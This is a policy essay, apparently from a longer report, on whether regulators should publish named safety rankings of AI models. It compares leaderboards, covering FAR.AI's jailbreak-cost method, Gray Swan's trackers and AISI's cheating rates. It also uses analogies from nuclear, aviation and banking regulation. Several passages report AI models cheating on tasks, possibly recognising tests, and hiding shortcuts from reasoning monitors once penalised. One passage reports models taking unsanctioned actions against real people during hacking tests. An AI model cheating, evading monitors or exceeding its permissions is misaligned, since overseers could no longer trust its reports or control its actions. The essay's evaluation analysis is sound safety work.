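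AISI's cheating rates also suit broad grades. OpenAI's three models cheated in 12.7% of runs combined, and Anthropic's two in 8.4%. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on that gap of 4.3 percentage points would be about ±2.5 points. They probably weren't entirely independent, since 475 runs on the 95 tasks in this set would mean five runs of each task. AISI's monitor may also have caught a larger share of some models' cheating than of others'. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but this seems more likely to have hidden cheating by OpenAI's models than to have exaggerated it. The results support the conclusion that OpenAI's models tried to cheat more often on these tasks, but not a ranking of all five models.

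Tests for deception, sabotage and other behaviour that a model might hide can't yet be used to compare developers. A low rate of misbehaviour could mean that the model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less. Those later models would nonetheless rank higher. A regulator could still name a model that it caught deceiving its testers, since a bad result shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, but it couldn't treat a competitor's clean result as evidence that the competitor's model is safer.

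## What existing AI safety leaderboards have shown

Nonprofits, testing companies and sellers of security software already publish safety rankings of rival AI models by name, which regulators mostly don't do. These rankings show that developers can differ enormously on the same test. There is much less evidence that developers or their customers have acted on the results.

### What it costs to break a model

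The widest gap comes from FAR.AI's ranking of four American models by the cost of jailbreaking them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI's staff arrived at the prices in July 2026. They collected 67 techniques for getting round safeguards, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500. The requests put to the models covered biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks.

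A single success could be luck, so the team counted only "universal" jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in an area. Running every attack on every request would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area. An attack had to succeed on half of those, and then on half of another 24, before the team tried it on all 72.

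| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The dollar figures are rough. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Much of the cost is the fee for using the model, so an expensive model probably looks harder to break than an equally well-protected cheap one. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because 1,000 random attacks could have missed a rare jailbreak. But the number of jailbreaks doesn't depend on model prices, and it puts the developers in the same order, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied.

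Conditions were nearly identical for all four models. The main difference was the limit on answer length, which was 8,192 tokens for Gemini, 30,000 for Grok and 128,000 for the other two. Gemini's limit cut off very few answers, and any effect would have made Gemini look safer. Software classified each attack as a success or a failure. The team checked 600 of these classifications by hand and found that the software had missed about 24% of the successful attacks but had counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. The totals for Gemini and Grok are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

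A model that scores zero can still be jailbroken. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although AISI's experts had built one for cyber requests in six hours. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. It regards its test as a minimum standard, which a developer could meet with defences that competitors already use.

The results by area are also more informative than the overall ranking. Gemini and Grok resisted biological requests much better than chemical, nuclear or explosive ones. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, suggested in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was partly because companies had started with biology, which their voluntary commitments emphasised. He also thought harmful questions were easier to tell from harmless ones in biology. The companies may have behaved a little like the English hospitals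 that worked hardest on whatever the government measured.

### Rankings that disagree

Gray Swan, the testing company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers far more models. In December 2026, it had 17 tests and reports on 78 models. It also runs public competitions to find new attacks. In one that ended in November, 4,508 people sent the models 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% broke a safeguard. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), which appears to describe the same tracker, reported that open-weight models did worst.

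Gray Swan also found that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. AISI had found that older OpenAI models cheated in 11% to 14% of runs. It is unclear from these figures whether OpenAI has improved its models since then or whether Gray Swan's ordinary tasks lead to less cheating than AISI's hacking exercises.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include AI companies, publishes safety grades for named systems in its AILuminate test, but it withheld the names when it added jailbreaks. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft edition, graded three systems "Very Good" and none "Excellent". MLCommons reported that 35 of the 39 text models tested got a lower grade under attack than without one.

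MLCommons had a good reason not to name anyone yet, because its automated grader passed 17.1% of unsafe answers and failed 29.7% of safe ones. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and another 15%. The grader would mark about 32% of the first model's answers unsafe (0.05 × 0.829 + 0.95 × 0.297) and 38% of the second's, so a threefold difference would almost disappear. MLCommons reduces the problem by comparing each system with a reference system graded by the same software, but small differences would still be hard to detect.

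Companies that sell AI security also publish rankings, and these can disagree. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked xAI's Grok 4.7 High third for security, although Grok 4.5 came last in FAR.AI's test. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* listed GPT-5.4 as the riskiest model, with 36% of attacks succeeding, just ahead of Grok 4.20 with 34%, a gap small enough to be chance. The same page ranked Grok as the most jailbroken model family and GPT as the fifth.

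These rankings cover different model versions and attacks, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But a company couldn't tell from comparing them whether xAI had improved its safeguards since July. Grok 4.7 may be much better protected than Grok 4.5, or F5's test may be easier.

The publishers also have different interests. A company that sells protection for AI systems benefits if models look vulnerable. Gray Swan sells tests to the developers it ranks, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings rigorous enough to cite when they release a model. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models do well on its tracker. Gray Swan has an independence policy and its results may be fair, but a developer at the bottom of the table could reasonably ask for an evaluator with no such ties.

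### Grading the company instead of the model

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do rather than how their models behave. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to early June, using 37 indicators such as whether a company tests for dangerous skills, protects whistleblowers and has a plan for controlling much more powerful systems. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

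| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

A few of the indicators are scores on public safety tests, but most measure company practices that testing a model can't reveal. A buyer might want to know, for example, that outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

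Good practices don't guarantee good safeguards, though, because a company can look carefully for risks without fixing what it finds. The experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, based on how thoroughly they look for risks. In FAR.AI's test, also from July 2026, Google's model had 249 universal jailbreaks and the other two companies' models had none.

The grades also depend more on judgement than test scores do. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators reflect the institute's own agenda, such as whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A regulator would need to leave out such indicators.

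### Whether anyone reacted

FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted copy of its report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their security. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, said publicly that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that Google was constantly improving its safeguards but didn't mention a specific fix. Anthropic credited its good result to sustained investment.

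In the expert attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. xAI made these changes before the leaderboard existed, so they can't be a response to it.

Gleave's experience suggests that private warnings don't work on every developer. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when FAR.AI reports a serious jailbreak, one developer treats it as a top priority and another replies that it's "not on our roadmap". Supporters of publication most want to influence the second kind of developer, but it is still unknown whether a public ranking would change its priorities.

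One visible effect of the institute's index is that companies answer its questions. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. Five also answered in 2026, including Meta and China's Z.ai. Some of their answers covered matters outsiders otherwise knew little about, such as whistleblowing policies. Answering is also an easy way for a company to do better on one of the indicators.

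It is harder to say whether the grades changed what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but laws in California and the EU were already pushing companies to publish such frameworks. Four companies' grades fell, perhaps partly because the institute had added indicators on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents. Despite two years of published grades, the four highest-ranked companies weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

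There is even less evidence about buyers. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety scores have won or lost AI developers any customers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require suppliers to meet FAR.AI's minimum standard, but none appears to have done so. Other researchers have taken notice of the leaderboard. For instance, it is cited in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which gathers evidence relevant to the EU's code of practice.

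Researchers could at least distinguish real progress from gaming. FAR.AI could test each company's next model with the kinds of attack it has published and with others it has held back. If a model improved equally on both, its developer would probably have strengthened its safeguards in general. If it improved only on the published kinds, the developer would have gamed the test, as some carmakers did when they strengthened only the driver's side. Neither result would prove that the ranking caused the improvement.

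### The best of 27

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from a leaderboard that doesn't measure safety. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people put the same question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of companies could test many versions privately before release and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

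Trying many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. Take Cedar, the imaginary developer whose model blocks 89% of attacks. In a test of 400 attacks, chance moves its score by about 1.6 percentage points in a typical run (one standard error). If Cedar tests *n* equally good versions, the best score will on average be

89 + 1.6 × *c*

where *c* is the amount, in standard errors, by which the highest of *n* random results tends to exceed the average. It is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.2 for five and 2.0 for 27. The last column gives the chance that at least one version reaches the 90% needed for an A.

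| Equally good versions tested | Average best score | Chance of an A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 29% |
| 2 | 89.9% | 49% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 82% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 97% |
| 27 | 92.1% | More than 99.9% |

Cedar would go from a probable B to a near-certain A without making any of its models safer. Meta's 27 versions presumably differed in quality, so part of its gain would have been real. An authority could remove the part of a gain that is due to luck by testing the chosen version again with new attacks, which would bring Cedar's score back to 89% on average. It could also test only models already on sale and publish every result, so that developers could not withhold any.

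Companies could also learn what the Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that even limited extra data from the Arena could raise a model's performance on a test of similar questions by up to 112%. They concluded that models were getting better at the Arena without improving in general.

The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. They argued that any company could submit as many versions as it liked, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about favouritism better than the one about luck, because the ranking would still exaggerate how good each model is if every company picked its best of 27 versions. The operators had already tightened their rules in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one it released.

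Safety testers try to prevent this by hiding their questions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and MLCommons doesn't publish its attacks. As with CAISI's secret tests, outsiders can't check the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators that hide some or all of what they do.

### Higher scores without safer models

A developer can also look safer simply because its model has become more capable. Ren and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of many models, they reduced the results of general tests to a single capability score and compared it with the results of safety tests. On many of the safety tests, the more capable models did better. A company could therefore announce progress on safety after training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

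Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that many safety scores still follow capability more closely than safety. It also points out that popular tests, including AILuminate, send a model only one message, while a real attacker can keep trying. Cisco sells AI security and runs its own leaderboard, so it stands to gain from this criticism, but its point about attackers is correct.

Scores on tests of jailbreak resistance seem to depend less on capability. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, an AISI researcher presented results from a competition the institute had run with Gray Swan. More capable models were somewhat harder to break, but capability explained only about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). He attributed the progress in safeguards mainly to the effort and money companies had put into them. A ranking of safeguards therefore gives buyers information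 that a ranking of capability doesn't.

Training a model against a measure can do more damage than choosing a flattering measure. Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, it penalised a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

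An authority that counted only the shortcuts a model mentioned in its reasoning would have reported a large improvement, even though part of the change was that the model had become harder to monitor. Google wasn't trying to improve a public score, and it cited the mistake as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A company under pressure to move up a league table might be less careful. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in an earlier, deliberate experiment. When the researchers penalised a model's reasoning, it kept cheating but hid its intent. Before publishing a behaviour score, an authority should ask whether the developer trained the model against anything similar. It should also judge the model by what it did, regardless of what its reasoning mentioned.

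### What a regulator would add

FAR.AI showed that a nonprofit can compare the safeguards of leading models without any legal powers. It couldn't compare the models' capabilities with their safeguards off, because only the developers can supply versions without safeguards. A regulator with powers like those of the EU's AI Office could demand those versions and find out whether a developer had changed its filters during a test.

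The power to compel developers would matter most if they became less willing to cooperate. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will create meaningful oversight. Whatever the answer for Anthropic, a company that chooses its own evaluators can replace them after a bad result. It can also close the account of a tester who keeps attacking its model, unless the law protects that tester.

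Public funding would also help if it were steady, though governments can cut budgets too. FAR.AI couldn't afford to run every attack on every request, and it left open-weight models out of its first edition while it worked out a fair standard for them. A public authority could pay for larger tests and repeat them every few months, and it wouldn't need to sell services to the companies it ranked.

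An official table might also displace some good private testing. Donors may see less reason to fund a private leaderboard if the government publishes one. Developers would concentrate on the official test, and buyers might ignore the others. That would be a loss, because tests that disagree can show what each one misses, as AISI's and FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5.5 did. Private testers can also move quickly. Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological safeguards each cover 54 models, far more than any government has publicly compared.

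Private testers are also useful because officials can't easily tell them to stop. CAISI's public reports stopped after the summer of 2026, but Gray Swan was still adding results for American models in November, and FAR.AI had promised to update its leaderboard with each major release. If the government had been the only publisher, buyers would have had no current safety comparison of OpenAI, Google and xAI.

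A regulator could strengthen the private testers instead of replacing them. It could require developers to give several approved organisations the same access, set common rules for reporting versions and errors, and publish their results next to its own. A levy on all the large developers could pay for this without making any tester dependent on a single developer. American car buyers already get separate ratings in a similar way, from NHTSA and IIHS.

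## Whether developers would stop cooperating with testers

AISI and CAISI can't require developers to provide their models, so publishing a ranking might lead the lowest-ranked companies to stop cooperating. The testers would then lose access to the models that most need testing.

### What consent buys

Developers that consent to testing give testers early models, versions with fewer safeguards and their engineers' time. CAISI's agreements also cover tests in classified settings, with experts from other agencies, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

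Cooperation also helps developers fix weaknesses. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

A tester with an ordinary customer account can still do a good deal:

| | With an ordinary account | With the developer's consent |
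|---|---|---|
| Start of testing | Release day | Weeks earlier |
| Safeguard tests | By trial and error | With inside knowledge of the defences |
| Behaviour tests | On the product as sold | Also on early versions, or with filters off |
| Capability tests | A lower bound, because the model may refuse | Close to the model's full ability |
| When a test finds a flaw | Customers are already exposed | The developer can fix it before release |

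An authority that lost all cooperation could therefore still publish a safeguard table, but it would lose most of its capability testing and the chance to catch a problem early.

Testers can't fall back on an ordinary account when a model isn't on general sale. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 only to approved organisations, so a tester that Anthropic left out couldn't buy access. If developers keep restricting their most dangerous models in this way, testers will depend most on developers' consent when testing those models.

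### Who has the last word on publication

Developers already have some control over what outside testers publish. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' terms for external testing of their 2025 models, relying partly on the companies' answers to its survey.

| Company | Least restricted version supplied | Longest access before release | What evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early snapshots | Not stated | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction |
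| OpenAI | No filters, no training to refuse | 2–3 weeks | Pre-release findings with approval; independent tests of the released model without it |
| Google DeepMind | Filters off | 3–5 weeks | Not stated; Google's own staff rate the severity of findings and write the reports |
| xAI | No filters, no training to refuse | More than 5 weeks | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction |
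| Z.ai | No filters, no training to refuse | Not stated | Their findings without approval, once the model is out |

The institute listed no terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Government testers negotiate their own agreements, which may be more generous or less so. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements with CAISI.

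A company can have good reasons to review an evaluator's report, such as removing a working jailbreak or correcting a mistake. OpenAI let METR publish its full report on GPT-5. But OpenAI has the final say over which of an evaluator's findings appear in the system card it publishes with each model.

Review rights are a bigger obstacle to a comparison than to a report on one model, because every developer has to agree. If each of five developers independently approves its own results 80% of the time, all five approve only about a third of the time. The developer with the worst results is the most likely to object, and a comparison without it would be much less useful.

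OpenAI's terms suggest a way around this. They treat pre-release work as confidential but let evaluators publish what they find by testing the released model independently. A comparison based only on such independent tests would not need anyone's approval.

### Who held the models back in September 2026

AISI has published results for named models since November 2024, so there is some evidence of how developers react. They have mostly kept cooperating. Beaumont credited this to the rigour of AISI's evaluations, but an AISI director could be expected to favour that explanation.

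Then, in September 2026, AISI did not get access to several important models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

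Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

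Nobody involved is reported to have complained about AISI's publications. The reason for the earlier refusal is less certain, because news reports describe it as Anthropic's decision and the refusal came three weeks before the White House request became public. Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to give foreign partners access. That fits both the policy the official described and the export controls that Washington had put on the previous Mythos model in June.

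The order of events also suggests that bad publicity did not drive the companies away. In July AISI published cheating rates in which all three OpenAI models did worse than both of Anthropic's. If embarrassment made developers leave, OpenAI should have left first. But OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, while Anthropic, which had done better, withheld a model.

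Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Bloomberg, cited in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

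By December AISI was publishing results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's return to full cooperation is harder to confirm, because neither Stan nor The Straits Times named an Anthropic model that AISI had received since the reversal.

AISI has also said publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*. This is a more serious embarrassment for the developers than a cheating rate.

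This record supports publication, but it covers only a few companies and a mild form of comparison. AISI has never named the developers in a side-by-side table of safeguards, which would probably hurt sales more than a table of hacking scores. Avoiding such a comparison may have helped it keep its access. CAISI's experience has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, after CAISI had published named scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but those scores made American companies look good.

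### What the Commons committee proposed

The September episode suggested that AISI could lose its access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. In *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) called the arrangement a system of patronage that depended on American companies and, officials suspected, on the American government.

Members of Parliament were already asking whether voluntary cooperation was enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan this in a letter on September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In October the business committee asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they work with AISI, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

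The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release. Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from the developer's. The cross-party committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommended closing all of them. The ones that matter most for publication are the lack of:

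- legal powers to get access to models;
- independent verification of developers' safety claims;
- a requirement for evidence of safety before release;
- mandatory reporting of incidents;
- a power to restrict or stop a model's deployment.

If AISI could demand models for testing, developers could no longer make their simplest threat, which is to refuse access. A developer that came last in one year's table could not keep its model out of the next year's. Independent verification would also make the results more useful to the public, who could compare a developer's claims with an official tester's findings.

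But Parliament's power is limited. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of selling there, but a developer could then launch later in Britain or not at all. If Washington forbade a company to share a model, a British law requiring it to do so could leave it unable to obey both governments. The EU has similar powers over a much larger market, so staying away would cost a developer more.

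A law can't easily compel candour either. Even if it makes a company hand over a model and documents, an engineer can still keep quiet about a suspicion that she hasn't written down. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and banking have dealt with this problem for decades, and all of them publish some findings and keep others secret.

### What nuclear operators and pilots tell in confidence

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the ratings in setting premiums.

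In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees found that this peer pressure was effective but depended on the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little response. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner's top executives left the next year, after INPO attacked their plans for reopening it.

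The NRC also publishes its own assessments. Since 2000 it has rated each reactor from green to red on inspection findings and on indicators such as unplanned shutdowns. Operators supply the indicator figures and NRC inspectors check them.

Published safety ratings can miss problems that insiders know about. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was in good standing under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's published system in early 2002, when workers discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid. Staff had seen acid deposits there for years.

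In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold incident reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations from the Critical Mass Energy Project, a public interest group that had sued for them. The court gave stronger protection to information that companies volunteer than to information the government requires, because companies might stop volunteering it. In 2019 the Supreme Court adopted a different test, which depends more on whether the owner keeps the information private, but the worry that disclosure could discourage cooperation remains.

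A crash in December 1974 showed the aviation industry the danger of not sharing safety warnings. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

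The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, asked pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database, so the industry can learn from mistakes without knowing who made them. Official crash investigations, however, name the airline.

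Denmark provides striking evidence that protection increases candour. In 2001 a new law required air traffic controllers and pilots to report safety incidents, but kept the reports confidential and protected the people who made them from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that reports from its controllers rose from about 15 to 980 in a year. The law also punished failure to report, which must account for some of the rise. But a penalty alone would probably have achieved much less, since controllers who kept quiet were hard to catch.

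### Secret bank ratings and public stress tests

Bank regulators compel banks to cooperate and also keep the results confidential. American examiners can demand almost any document from a bank. They rate it from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, under a system called CAMELS. The bank learns its rating but may not disclose it, partly because depositors who saw a poor rating might all withdraw their money at once, which could destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

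Secrecy can also let problems persist. A review by the US Federal Reserve found that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Those warnings were private, and they worked no better than the confidential ratings given to Wisconsin hospitals.

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, the Fed and other regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest American banks would lose in a deeper recession, and in May they published each bank's results. Ten banks needed to raise a total of about $75 billion. Naming them didn't start the run that critics had feared, and most of the ten soon raised money from private investors.

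In *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied how bank share prices reacted to the stress test. Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares did worse at banks whose shortfall was bigger than investors had expected. The researchers concluded that the test had helped calm the panic by giving investors information they lacked.

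The government also calmed investors by promising capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, so a bank with a bad result could still cover its shortfall. Investors had to believe the results, too. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

The Fed later made published stress tests routine. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner examined them in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017). They pointed out that if good news lifts one bank's shares by 3% and bad news lowers another's by 3%, the average change is zero, although investors learned something about both. They therefore measured the size of each movement regardless of direction, and found that prices moved more than usual and trading increased when results came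 out. Riskier and more indebted banks were affected most.

They also found no sign that the official results had reduced private analysts' research. This is weak evidence that an official AI table would not displace private testing, since bank analysts have paying clients, whereas many AI evaluators rely on donors.

Banks couldn't withdraw from the Fed's stress tests, but they could challenge the method. The Fed kept the details of its models secret, partly so that banks couldn't tailor their business to them. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models. An AI authority could face similar lawsuits over its test questions.

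### When disclosure does harm

Economists have a more general argument for keeping test results secret. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that accurate information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before people have agreed to share a risk. Suppose a flood that no one can prevent will destroy one of two farmers' harvests, and neither knows whose. They can agree to split whatever survives, so that both will eat. But if a forecaster names the unlucky farmer before they agree, the other has no reason to share, so the unlucky one loses that insurance and goes hungry.

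Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner applied this idea to banks in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). In a simplified version of their argument, four banks each need to sell an asset for at least $10 million to pay for a worthwhile project. The regulator knows what each asset is worth, but the buyers and the banks don't. Buyers pay the average value of the assets they can't tell apart.

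| What the regulator reveals | Good times (assets worth 14, 12, 10 and 8) | Bad times (assets worth 12, 10, 8 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four banks get 11 and go ahead | All four would get 8.5, so none goes ahead |
| Every value | Three go ahead | Two go ahead |
| Only which bank is weakest | Three get 12 and go ahead | Three get 10 and go ahead |

In good times the regulator does best by disclosing nothing, because the stronger banks enable the weakest to sell its asset too. In bad times no bank sells if the regulator discloses nothing. Naming only the weakest bank then saves more projects than full disclosure, which also identifies the bank whose asset is worth 8.

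An equally strong case for secrecy about AI safety is hard to make. Unlike a farmer, who can't move his field out of the flood, a company that learns its AI model has weak safeguards can switch to another. News that a bank is weak can make it fail, but a model doesn't become less safe when customers leave, leaving aside what attackers might do with the news. Hiding the results would make users of safer models subsidise insurance for users of riskier ones, and give both groups little reason to choose a safer model.

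The theory fits AI developers' finances somewhat better. A bad result might prevent a startup from raising money for better safeguards. That seems to be a reason to give developers time to respond, and perhaps to publish broad grades, rather than to hide results permanently.

### What an authority without legal powers could publish

Practices in these industries partly support the rule that regulators can publish the results of compulsory tests but have to protect information volunteered to them. Stress tests fit the rule because they are compulsory and public, as do pilots' reports and INPO's ratings, which are voluntary and private. But CAMELS ratings remain secret even though they come from compulsory examinations, and Denmark had to protect reports that it had made compulsory.

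A better guide is whether the authority could get the information without help from the person who has it. The NRC can safely publish a reactor's unplanned shutdowns because an operator can't easily hide one. But only the controller may know that two aircraft came too close, so publishing his name would probably lead to fewer reports. American officials may soon have to make this distinction for AI, because a White House task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. Officials may not learn of a near miss inside a developer's own systems unless the developer reports it, whereas an attack on another company will usually come to light anyway.

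For AI tests, this guide suggests drawing the line between published and confidential findings roughly where OpenAI's terms draw it. An authority could buy access to every leading model on sale, test its safeguards and behaviour, and publish the results by name. It would keep confidential what developers told it voluntarily and what it found in unreleased versions, at least until the developers had had time to fix any problems.

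The authority should also publish results whether or not a developer cooperates. Elm, the imaginary developer whose model blocks only 72% of attacks, could avoid last place by withdrawing if the table covered only volunteers. If the authority tests whatever is on sale, Elm comes last whether or not it cooperates, and withdrawing would only lose it the private warnings that could help it do better next time.

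Developers would still worry that what their engineers tell testers in private could end up in the public test. NASA's role in aviation suggests having different organisations do the private testing and the public comparison. For example, AISI could keep working privately with developers while a consumer or standards body ran the public comparison without seeing AISI's notes. Developers would then have less reason to withhold information from AISI.

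This arrangement wouldn't cover models such as Mythos 5.1, which an authority can't buy, or capability tests that need a version without safeguards. In those cases, an authority without legal powers can publish only what the developer allows and, as AISI found in September, what the developer's government allows.

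## Whether published results would help attackers and rivals

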